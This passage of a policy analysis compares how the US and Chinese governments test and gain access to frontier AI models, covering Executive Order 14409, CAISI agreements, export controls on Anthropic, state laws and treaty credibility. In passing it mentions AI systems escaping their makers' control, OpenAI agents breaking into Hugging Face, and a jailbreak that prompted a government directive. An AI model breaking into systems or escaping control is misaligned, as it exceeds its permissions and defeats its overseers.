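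Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. It leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult other officials, but the phrase could refer to setting the threshold, judging a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both and objects that nobody outside would catch an error if the same official sets the standard and applies it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and don't depend on money from AI developers.

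The benchmark measures only hacking, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a pathogen. CAISI's agreements could still cover such a model because they refer more broadly to national security risks.

Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework with three parts. Under the first, developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as a covered frontier model. Officials can hardly answer without testing the model, or at least seeing the developer's own results, so they need some access before the 30-day period begins. The order does not limit how long this assessment may take.

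Under the second and best-known part, developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before they offer it to "other trusted partners". These partners are selected organisations, such as banks or power grid operators, that get a model early so they can repair their systems before attackers have it. Press accounts often describe the period as 30 days before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), a close reading by a legal scholar, calls that description mistaken.

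Suppose a company wants to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 December. Under the order, the government's access would begin on 1 September at the earliest. If the 30 days were counted back from public release instead, it would begin on 1 November, a month after the banks started using the model. The order does not cover the December date or specify whether government access continues after 1 October.

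The words "up to" set a maximum, so a company that allowed officials five days would still comply with the text. An earlier draft had 90 days, and the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Trump rejected that draft out of concern that it would stifle innovation.

Under the third part, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order sets no criteria for choosing them and no deadline for ending the early-access stage. Just Security points out that a model could in principle stay in that stage indefinitely, available to the government and a few favoured companies but never to the public.

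Clause (c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. It applies only to "this section", so it does not restrict what an agency may do under another law. The clause does not mention compulsory reporting or testing, but the order does not authorise those either. Under section 5, the order creates no right that a private party could enforce in court. If officials kept a model for 40 days, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order. It would have to rely on its own agreement or on other laws, such as the one that makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets.

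### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework at about the time the order required. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported the White House's confirmation on 3 August, and the next day officials went through the document with staff from more than a dozen companies. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an account of the meeting for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) wrote that participants were still discussing whether they needed another session, and that no single department or official was in charge.

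The White House decided to show the details of its AI framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The text was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents a company from sharing a model with a foreign government.

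The framework's scope is known only from people who described it to reporters. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three of them as saying that it concentrates on the leading closed models and exempts open-weight ones. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) adds that it applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, as measured by benchmarks. This probably covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might fall outside. Ramkumar's sources also thought that a company and the White House could disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means.

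The exemption for open weights mainly affects when the government can examine a model, since officials can download a published one like anyone else. The government sees closed models before release, when it can still ask for changes, but it may first see an open-weight model on the day of release, after which nobody can recall it. Defenders of the exemption point out that open models have so far been less capable than the best closed ones.

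### Whether the system amounts to licensing

A voluntary system gives a government only what companies choose to show it, but the government can expect much more if refusal carries a penalty. Many critics think refusal now carries one, and their evidence comes mostly from June 2026.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used export controls to direct Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 is very good at finding security flaws in software, and Fable 5 is the version with more safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, probably because it couldn't readily check the nationality of millions of online users. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a jailbreak found by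 Amazon apparently triggered the directive, and criticises the decision for resting on no formal tests or agreed threshold. The ban has since ended.

Two weeks later, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. The company said the government had requested this and that it had told officials who the partners were. According to 高, officials also approved the users one by one. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis for the think tank Center for American Progress by Conner, who later listed the open questions, concludes that the government now sets the standards for these models and decides who gets them early and when the public gets them.

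Executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged later. According to 高, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the system "soft compliance", saying that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model.

The law counts against this reading, because the order disclaims licensing and invokes no statute that could support it. Just Security expects courts would quickly block a permit requirement that had no statute behind it. Even a statute might run into First Amendment problems if courts treated a model or its output as speech. A licensing scheme would then need clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and the requirement for clear standards would be hard to meet with a secret benchmark. The Brennan Center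 concludes that developers can apparently release a model over the government's objections, though they know they might suffer for it.

Some critics have the opposite complaint. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the order outlines a workable system that fails because nobody has to take part. The Congressional Research Service likewise warns of gaps if major developers decline to join or if the criteria are too narrow. The system also exempts every open-weight model and perhaps Meta's and SpaceX's closed ones, which would be strange for a licensing system. The leading companies may not feel especially coerced, either. Just Security argues that they have their own reasons to want a partnership that marks them as trusted and puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

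For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, "licensing in practice" still seems a fair description of the summer of 2026. None of them could sensibly have planned a major release without asking what the White House thought of it. But the evidence is mainly two episodes within a month, both from before the framework was finished and both about who could use a model. Neither is known to have given government testers deeper access, although a government that can delay a launch is in a strong position to ask for it.

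### The accord of 29 September 2026

The latest agreement is a voluntary safety pact between the White House and leading AI companies, which came after a series of incidents in which AI systems had escaped their makers' control. At the White House on 29 September, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Nearly six weeks later, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether they kept their promises, according to the Associated Press.

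On that evidence, the accord should not count as additional government access, because it leaves inspection to the companies themselves. The government might learn the results through CAISI or the August framework, but it could already have asked for them that way. The voluntary commitments that companies made under President Biden offered more access, because the companies also agreed to share details of their models with the new institute at the Commerce Department.

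### Powers in reserve

The federal government has once required AI developers to disclose information, through Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Any company training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department its training plans, who held the weights, how it protected them, and the results of its own safety tests.

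This was outside-the-box access, meaning that officials received reports about a model but had no right to run it. The duty began earlier than China's filing requirement because it applied during training and did not depend on a public launch. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports but never completed it. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so the duty lasted less than 15 months.

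The act itself goes further than Biden's order. It allows the president to require reports, take sworn testimony and inspect a company's records, premises and property when necessary to administer the act. A government lawyer could argue that this covers a server holding a model's weights. The company would reply that Congress was thinking of factories and stockpiles, and that an inspection must serve some purpose within the act. No court has settled the question for AI models. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

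In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted freer use of the models and was not asking to inspect them. It eventually labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which can cause a company to lose government business. The Brennan Center notes that a federal judge found this an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. The administration was still defending the designation in court that summer.

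The export control statute also allows the Commerce Department to demand and inspect the records of companies that the controls cover. It would be a fairly small step from suspending access to a model, as in June, to demanding the test results that show whether the suspension is still necessary. Demanding the weights would be a much larger step, and a company would have good reason to fight it.

The government is also a customer. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued on 5 June 2026, directs officials to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff and to work with industry on securing them, which could include joint testing. An agency that runs a model on its own classified network every day may learn as much about it as a tester with a 30-day window. How far the agency may probe the model depends on the contract, which was the subject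 of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

On paper, none of these powers is as broad as China's National Intelligence Law. An American company can also sue the government with a realistic chance of winning, as Anthropic did. But a lawsuit takes months, and the models went offline immediately after the June directive. The government can therefore get a company to cooperate in the meantime, even under a power that a court might eventually strike down.

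### State laws

The compulsory rules now in force come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report on it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

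Large developers must also regularly send the same state emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, including models the public has never seen. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face came from this kind of internal setting. China's Measures exempt internal use, and the federal framework is tied to a planned release, so the state office has a clearer legal right to information about internal use than either national regulator. However, it receives only a summary written by the company, and the law gives state officials no right to question the model themselves.

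New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act is similar but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state has a testing body comparable to CAISI, so even if the laws gave officials a copy of a model, the states would still need to find people who could examine it.

The administration wants to replace such laws with a single federal policy. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that aimed to discourage state rules on AI, and told White House advisers to seek legislation from Congress that would override them. The order alone can't repeal a state law. In 高's summary, OpenAI wants a national standard to replace the state rules, while Anthropic opposes overriding them unless the federal law is at least as strong. Anthropic also supports compulsory testing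 and would let the government block the release of high-risk models.

### Proposals in Congress

Several bills would establish a legal basis for federal access. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which outlines security testing for frontier models. Members of Congress have also introduced a bipartisan FRONTIER Act and an AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress wants any such law to let the executive branch temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with judicial review and mandatory disclosure as safeguards.

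By the November 2026 elections, Congress had not passed a law requiring developers to show the federal government their unreleased models. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reported on 5 November that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wanted the Congress that convenes in January, when Democrats take over the majority, to set those standards. Until Congress passes a law requiring access, a developer can decline to give it without breaking any law specific to the issue, though it may face other consequences.

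## The two systems applied to the same models

A company might build four models and keep all their weights on its own servers: a public chatbot, a research model for its own staff only, a model with strong hacking ability for selected partners, and a model sold only to other businesses. If the company is Chinese, what officials see depends mainly on who uses each model, whereas if it is American, it depends mainly on how capable the model is and whether the company has an agreement with CAISI.

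### A public chatbot

In China, the company needs both an algorithm filing and a generative AI filing, so officials read its documents and question the chatbot through a test account before launch. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 who had guided companies through this process. The lawyers described a loop in which officials test the model, the company fine-tunes it, and officials test it again until they are satisfied. One lawyer said it isn't really possible to fail, though a company can get stuck in the loop for a long time. A company that refused to take part would have no filing number and could not lawfully launch.

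Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang as reporting that, according to lawyers, many firms merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, argues that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The interviews support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), which compares the Chinese and British registers, also supports him by describing official verification in China as a precondition for entering the market. Zhang's description seems to better fit the lighter registration for applications that run on someone else's filed model.

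In the United States, CAISI may test the chatbot before release if the company is one of the five with an agreement. The testers often get a copy with weaker safeguards, and they check whether it can help with hacking or weapons, not whether it makes political errors. If the company has no agreement and the chatbot's hacking ability is unremarkable, federal officials will probably first see it at its public release. In either case, the company can decline testing without breaking a federal law.

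Most chatbots come from companies that have no agreement with CAISI, so Beijing sees more of the typical chatbot than Washington does. Washington probably learns more than Beijing about the worst things the few most capable chatbots could do.

### A research model used only inside the company

Neither government has a routine right to see this model, even if it writes code and runs experiments for a year. In China it falls under the exemption for internal research and use, which *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) also notes.

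Officials might not learn much about this kind of work from launching the model either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that China's rules cover a model's output more completely than any other regime it compares, but cover agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, "not at all". A chatbot that gives impeccable answers about history may still behave badly when given a computer and a long task.

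The Federal Register text of the American order lets a developer ask about models "under development". But the 30-day access period depends on a planned release to partners, and a model kept for internal use has no release date. CAISI's agreements are more useful for such models, since CAISI has tested models that remain unreleased. The company still chooses which models to show, and it may be especially reluctant to show one that gives it an advantage in its own research.

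A refusal would have no automatic consequence in either country. A Chinese security agency could then use its reserve powers, while California would get a written summary of the risks if the developer were large enough.

### A hacking model for selected partners

Companies make special versions of their models for security partners because ordinary safeguards also hinder defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate because the guardrails on American models blocked its requests.

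If the partners are all companies, the Chinese developer can argue that it isn't offering a public service and so needs no generative AI filing. Z.ai came close to this case in August 2026 with its next model, GLM-5.3. Alongside the model, it published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai kept the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners. It also held back the weights for two weeks while those partners evaluated the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

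Z.ai presented the staged release as its own programme. Officials may have been involved, but the filing rules did not entitle them to access the model without safeguards before the partners did. Through a filing for the public version, they would have seen the model with its safeguards on.

Beijing may be gaining another means of control over AI models. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reported in July that China's Commerce Ministry had discussed export controls on closed and open models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. It linked the talks to worry about the models' hacking ability (FDD, 2026). Export controls restrict where a model may go, but they do not by themselves give inspectors anything to test.

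In the United States, the White House wrote Executive Order 14409 with this kind of model in mind. The government can have access to the model for up to 30 days before the partners do, and it helps choose those partners. The order sets no penalty for refusing, but the June 2026 directive against Anthropic suggests what a company might fear. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence even to let its own foreign employees in the United States use the models. On 26 June a second letter exempted those employees and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. The controls ended on 30 June, 18 days after they began, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

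The pressure apparently also gave the government some access. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that Anthropic had to explain and demonstrate its classifiers, the filters that make Fable refuse dangerous requests, over "agonising rounds of negotiation" before the government accepted the model's release.

The directive responded to a reported way around the safeguards, so it is only indirect evidence of how Washington would treat a company that refused testing. Its legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that three of the Commerce Department's own advisory opinions hold that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that a bill pending in Congress would grant the power the letter relied on. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down.

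### A model sold only to businesses

Article 2 of the Measures exempts a model that never reaches the mainland public, but people in the industry told Bit Wise that officials interpret "public-facing" broadly enough to cover some products meant only for companies. Baidu, for instance, made one algorithm filing for its ERNIE chatbot and another, as a supplier of technical support, for the products it sells to businesses. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* finds that by 2025 generative AI technical support made up a fifth of all registrations. Technical support filings are also easier to make, because they require paperwork but no test account.

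The supplier's customers also affect whether it files. A firm that uses the model to schedule deliveries needs nothing from the CAC, but one that wants to build a public chatbot has to choose a foundation model that has completed a generative AI filing. A supplier that refuses to file can therefore stay in business but loses part of its market, which gives it a reason to accept a review that the Measures may not require. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) reports that when some companies saw the testing requirements, they gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses instead.

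The American system does not distinguish between public and business customers. CAISI might test the model as it would a chatbot if OpenAI sold it, but if a small firm sold it to insurers, officials would probably never look at it unless the government bought it. Mayer Brown explains that, on a broad reading of the June letter, a business service with foreign users might still need an export licence.

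### The four models side by side

| Model and country | Legal basis and cost of refusal | Coverage | Timing | Depth | Use of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot, China | Binding; no lawful launch | Nearly all such services | Before launch, with contact afterwards | Black-box, plus documents | Officials can withhold the filing number |
| Public chatbot, US | Voluntary; no legal penalty | Mainly five developers | Before and after release | Often grey-box | Mostly private advice to the developer and other agencies |
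| In-house model, China | No routine duty; security laws in reserve | Exempt | None fixed | None required | No routine findings |
| In-house model, US | Voluntary; no federal penalty | Whatever a partner company chooses to show | By agreement | Up to grey-box, by agreement | Private advice |
| Hacking model for partners, China | Probably no duty to file; security laws in reserve | Probably exempt | None fixed | None required | No routine findings |
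| Hacking model for partners, US | Voluntary, with export controls as a possible threat | Closed models above a secret threshold | Up to 30 days before partners get it | Unspecified; grey-box under some CAISI agreements | Helps officials choose partners; may lead to delay |
| Business-only model, China | Binding in some cases; refusal can cost customers | Uncertain, broader in practice than on paper | Around launch | Documents; black-box if officials want a full filing | Officials can withhold the filing number in a full review |
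| Business-only model, US | Voluntary; no legal penalty | Partner companies, or models above the threshold | By agreement, or up to 30 days before partners get it | Often grey-box for partner companies; otherwise none | Mostly private advice |

The Chinese system is broad and enforceable, but its routine tests are mostly about content. The American system covers few models and depends on companies' continuing consent, but it can test models for dangerous abilities before release. If a test finds a problem, the CAC can itself withhold the filing number, whereas CAISI can only report the problem and leave another agency to find a legal basis for acting.

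Sheehan draws broadly the same comparison. He calls the Chinese requirements "far more burdensome" than anything in Trump's order and says the 2023 rules were mainly meant to keep models within China's controls on information. He praises CAISI's skilled staff and its work with companies on security risks. Carvao emphasises the resemblance instead, arguing in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* in May 2026 that Washington's push to test models was very close to a tool China already had. That fairly describes the timing, since both governments want to see a public chatbot before its users do. It fits the hacking model less well, because the American order singles it out and the Chinese filing rules probably don't cover it.

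### Whether compulsory access is deeper

For public chatbots, the American government seems to see more than the Chinese government does, because its voluntary agreements with companies often give it deeper access than China's compulsory review provides.

This comparison can't show that compulsion makes access shallower, because the two governments are also looking for different things. A regulator concerned about what a chatbot tells the public can learn most of what it needs by reading the chatbot's answers, while one concerned about hacking has more reason to ask for a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

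Comparing programmes within each country avoids some of this difficulty. In the United States, compulsory rules have given officials little access to models. Biden's reporting order and California's law both required information about models, but neither gave officials a model to run. CAISI got access to models by agreement.

China also has voluntary testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, invited companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT planned to issue certificates and publish the results, and the tests included the security of coding models. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that CAICT had expanded its benchmark to include frontier risks, for which the compulsory filing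 has no pass mark. In both countries, the known government-linked tests that come closest to measuring dangerous abilities are voluntary.

This pattern has practical reasons. A procedure for more than a thousand services has to be cheap to run and standardised, whereas CAISI can negotiate with five companies individually. The companies also benefit from voluntary testing, which can give them early warning of a flaw or a certificate to show customers. They may hand over more when they have some say in how officials protect what they share.

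Compulsion does give a government access to companies that would rather not be tested. Suppose two of ten developers know that their models would fail a hacking test. If testing is voluntary, both can stay away, and the government may see eight good results and conclude that the industry is in good shape. Even a fairly crude compulsory test has a chance of catching those two. The American agreements have this weakness, and better tests for the companies that take part won't fix it.

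China's compulsory power is also deeper if reserve powers count, since its security laws would very probably cover the weights of all four models. But the deepest access that Chinese officials are known to have comes from published weights, which no law requires companies to publish. Foreign officials can use published weights too. For example, CAISI completed an assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai released it.

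The American system isn't purely voluntary either. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies joining the new framework may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attempts to break its safeguards. If they answer because they remember what happened to Anthropic, the government owes some of its deeper access to a threat. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in May that the administration didn't need coercive authority because the leading labs were already letting CAISI test their models. The directive came a month later, and it would be harder to argue now that cooperation and coercion are separate.

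### Evidence that could change the comparison

The claim that Chinese testing is mostly about content is the least certain part of the comparison. Officials don't publish what they ask through the test accounts. Some of Bit Wise's lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the testing to other agencies, which Bit Wise could not identify. All the insiders expected content to come first, but they were speaking in 2024, when models were much worse at hacking.

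The reviewers may also have better technical help than the filing rules suggest. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* explains that the industry ministry does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules, partly through CAICT. Results from CAICT's voluntary tests could therefore reach the people who decide on filings. Sheehan also thinks the regulators, who had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022, now understand them much better after years of meeting with companies and reviewing their tests.

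Proof that the CAC regularly tests copies without safeguards, or that it has held back a chatbot because it was too good at hacking, would count heavily against the content-centred reading. Official statements of concern are weaker evidence, because a regulator can worry about a danger for years before testing for it. Wagner and a colleague at Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that the regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks.

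Chinese rules could also change faster than American ones. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat an earlier version of TC260's safety framework as a roadmap for future standards, including ones on loss of control. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that Beijing could build on the existing pre-launch assessments to cover severe risks. That seems right for the chatbot, because the reviewers, the filing system and the penalty are already in place. It is much less convincing for the in-house model, which the present rules don't cover. The paper says the Measures established government oversight of frontier AI development, but they mostly apply to the launch of public services.

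The American framework is secret, and its terms could change this comparison in either direction. It might commit companies to supply copies without safeguards for a fixed period, which would make American access deeper and harder to revoke than it looks. Or it might allow only a few days of ordinary questioning, in which case the American advantage in depth would rest almost entirely on CAISI's separate agreements. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the companies that have read the text are the big ones, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Outsiders may not learn the terms for a long time, since the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the review of covered models to work as a classified intelligence function.

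Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out that American reviewers will start to consider the content of models' answers. The Center for American Progress worries that the administration could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

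## Whether a government can offer a rival more than it has itself

Neither the Chinese nor the American government has a routine right to inspect a model that a company keeps for its own use. If either offered to open such models to the other, the other would reasonably ask how it planned to get hold of them. The upper-limit claim turns this doubt into a general rule: a government cannot credibly offer a rival more access than it holds itself. The argument for it has three premises:

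- An offer is credible only if the government can deliver what it offers.
- Delivery takes power over developers, because they hold the models.
- A government's present access to models shows how much power over developers it has.

A government that can only query models at home can't credibly offer a rival their weights. Depth and coverage of access have to be compared separately, because a government can have deeper access than its rival but to fewer models. Washington could offer copies of a few companies' models without safeguards, since CAISI already gets these, but an offer to test every public chatbot would exceed CAISI's own access. Beijing is in roughly the opposite position, with broader but shallower access.

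### Objections to the premises

A government has to be able to deliver what it offers when it falls due, which may be long after the signing. In the meantime it can pass the law it needs, as many governments did to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) describes a promise that Jimmy Carter made with no agreed way of keeping it. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, he undertook to free American oil prices from government controls by the end of 1980, although Congress was blocking the move, as it had under the two presidents before him. He broadly kept the promise, though late, by deciding in April 1979 to lift the controls gradually through administrative action, so that prices would reach world levels by October 1981.

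Putnam thinks the summit itself changed the outcome. Some officials in each government already favoured what the other governments were asking for but had been losing the argument at home, and the deal helped them win it. An agreement on AI testing might work the same way. Anthropic and some members of Congress already want compulsory testing, and Chinese planners have promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. A deal could give them enough influence at home to bring about the access it promised.

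Such promises have also failed. Congress refused to abolish a customs rule that American negotiators had agreed to give up in the Kennedy Round of trade talks, and Prime Minister Sato of Japan could not keep his promise to President Nixon on textiles. Carter was also lucky to have a way around Congress. A president who promised China a look at every unreleased frontier model would probably need Congress to authorize it, and Congress has not yet given the federal government that access either.

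The premise about present access is the weakest of the three, because it ignores powers that a government has but hasn't used. China's security laws would very probably let Beijing obtain model weights that the CAC's reviewers never ask for. In early June 2026, few people would have guessed from CAISI's voluntary agreements that the Commerce Department was about to force Anthropic to suspend two models. But export controls let Washington block foreign access to a model, and an offer of access would require the power to grant it. The controls might still help indirectly, if a company agreed to foreign testing to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department.

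A government may not need any power over developers to deliver the access it offers a rival, if the developers are willing. Anthropic gave Britain's AI Security Institute its Mythos model for safety testing, and the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get it, according to the newsletter writer tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. That doesn't show a foreign government getting more access than the developer's own government, since the American agency CAISI also has an agreement with Anthropic. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a case that comes closer. The British institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit, demonstrated how organisations could inspect each other's code and then run it on private data without revealing the data. Harack's account names no American agency among the participants, so a foreign government can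 apparently help a company develop a new kind of examination without the company's own government taking part.

Britain is an ally, though. An American company would worry much more about theft if the testers came from China, and the US government could forbid the visit. Chinese developers that want foreign customers might have a commercial reason to accept American testers, but they would also need their government's permission. A developer's consent can therefore replace the power to compel it, as long as its government does not object.

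Given these objections, whether the claim is true depends on what it means to "hold" access. If the word covers only exercised access, the claim is false, because governments have delivered things they did not have when they promised them. If it also covers any access a government could get by using its reserve powers, passing a law or asking for it, the claim is close to true by definition and of little use to a negotiator. A weaker but more useful claim is that the further an offer goes beyond exercised access, the more things have to go right before delivery, and the less a rival should count on it.

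### An offer of 30 days

Suppose one government offers the other's testers 30 days of black-box access to each new frontier model before its public release. The testers would get an account with a quota of questions, but not the weights or a copy without safeguards.

Both governments already have something close to this access for some models. Chinese officials question public chatbots through a test account, while CAISI's agreements and Executive Order 14409 give American officials early access to some leading models. Each government would therefore be offering roughly no more than it has itself, at least for public chatbots from the largest companies. Each would still need a good deal that it doesn't have.

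| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A statute, or a clause in each developer's agreement, that delays release for 30 days; an export licence if controls apply; terms for sharing company secrets | A new condition in the CAC's filing practice; authority to admit foreign officials; a separate rule for models that need no filing |
| Consent | Every developer whose models the offer covers, and Congress if the offer needs a statute | Little formal consent from developers, but their practical cooperation; agreement among the regulators and security agencies |
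| Staff | People to run the accounts, watch for misuse and settle disputes, probably from CAISI | The same, probably from the CAC with technical help from the industry ministry |

The main legal gap in the United States is that companies don't have to delay releasing a model. Washington could ask each company to sign a clause agreeing to a delay, but the offer would not cover companies that refused. The June directive could also cause a problem, because it treated a foreigner's remote use of a model as an export. If the Commerce Department applied that reading to another model, it would have to license the testers the White House had invited.

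Beijing could probably add the 30 days without a new statute, since the CAC is used to creating requirements through practice. But the Measures do not clearly authorise it to give an account to foreign officials, and Article 19 requires officials to protect the trade secrets they learn. Beijing might also have to reconcile the offer with the export controls it proposed in October 2026.

Suppose a company plans to release a chatbot on 1 March and gives foreign testers an account on 30 January, so that they have the promised 30 days. On 10 February a competitor launches a better one, and the company moves its release to 15 February. The CAC can stop a Chinese company from doing this by withholding the filing number until March. American officials can telephone an American company to object, and after the events of June it may well listen. But it would break no law by going ahead, and the testers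 would then have had only 16 days.

The Chinese company could also post the weights on 15 February and wait until March to launch the chatbot, because the Measures don't say whether posting weights counts as providing a service. Foreign testers would then have much deeper access than anyone had offered them, but too late to warn the company before the weights were released. A serious agreement would have to define "release" to include both publishing weights and giving selected partners early access.

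Staffing limits how many models an offer could cover. The CAC recently completed 133 filings in two months. If each service had needed a 30-day foreign test, about 65 tests would have been running at any moment. CAISI has averaged about two evaluations a month, using people who speak the developer's language and work for the same government. An offer covering half a dozen models a year from each country looks manageable, but one covering everything the Chinese system reviews does not, even though Beijing has that access at home.

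The host's staff would also have to monitor how the testers used their account. A rival could use a large number of answers to help train its own model, so the host would want a quota, and the testers would want one big enough to be useful. The testers would also want to protect their questions because, as Harack points out, a test about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can read every question, so the testers should probably treat each question as usable only once.

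### Being able to deliver and being believed

Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break an agreement it could keep, from involuntary defection, in which it wants to keep the agreement but can't get the necessary support at home. The leaders at Bonn worried mostly about involuntary defection. Carter told reporters afterwards that "each of us has been careful not to promise more than he can deliver", which is close to the upper-limit claim.

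In Putnam's account, negotiators bargain at two tables, one with foreigners and the other with the people at home whose support the agreement needs. He calls this support ratification, and it need not involve a vote. If a debtor government agrees to an austerity programme and the labour unions won't cooperate, ratification has failed. American AI developers are in much the same position as those unions. They have no constitutional say over an agreement with China, but a voluntary testing scheme collapses if they don't take part.

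Ratification need not be democratic either. In 1930, Japan's constitution gave the military a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. China's security agencies might have a similar say over foreign testers, whatever the CAC had agreed to. Putnam also warns against treating a state as a single person with one opinion, which is easy to do when writing about Beijing.

Putnam calls the range of agreements that would survive at home a negotiator's "win-set". A larger win-set makes agreement more likely, but it also makes the negotiator easier to press for concessions. A small one gives the negotiator a good excuse for refusing. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, 1960) had already explained why. A government can gain by limiting its own power to concede, if the other side can see the limit. In his example, the American executive negotiates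 under a law that Congress won't change in time, so its partners can see that its position is firm.

A government that wants to offer little has a reason to keep its own access at home limited, or at least to keep quiet about how much it has. An American negotiator can tell China that the companies and the courts would never allow inspection of model weights, and the excuse is believable because it is largely true. A Chinese negotiator who says that a company won't cooperate will sound much less convincing.

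Schelling was writing mostly about holding out for a better bargain, but his reasoning also applies to keeping a promise. A government's promise is more credible if the government has arranged to suffer for breaking it. The terms usually have to be public, because a government can't stake its reputation on terms that nobody else has seen. The American framework is secret, and so are the questions that Chinese officials ask through their test accounts, so at present neither arrangement does much to make its government's promises credible to the other.

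He also warns that a contract with a third party can be weaker than it looks, because the third party can agree to release you from it. CAISI's agreements have this problem. CAISI has already renegotiated those with its first partners, and a foreign government relying on the terms would have had no say.

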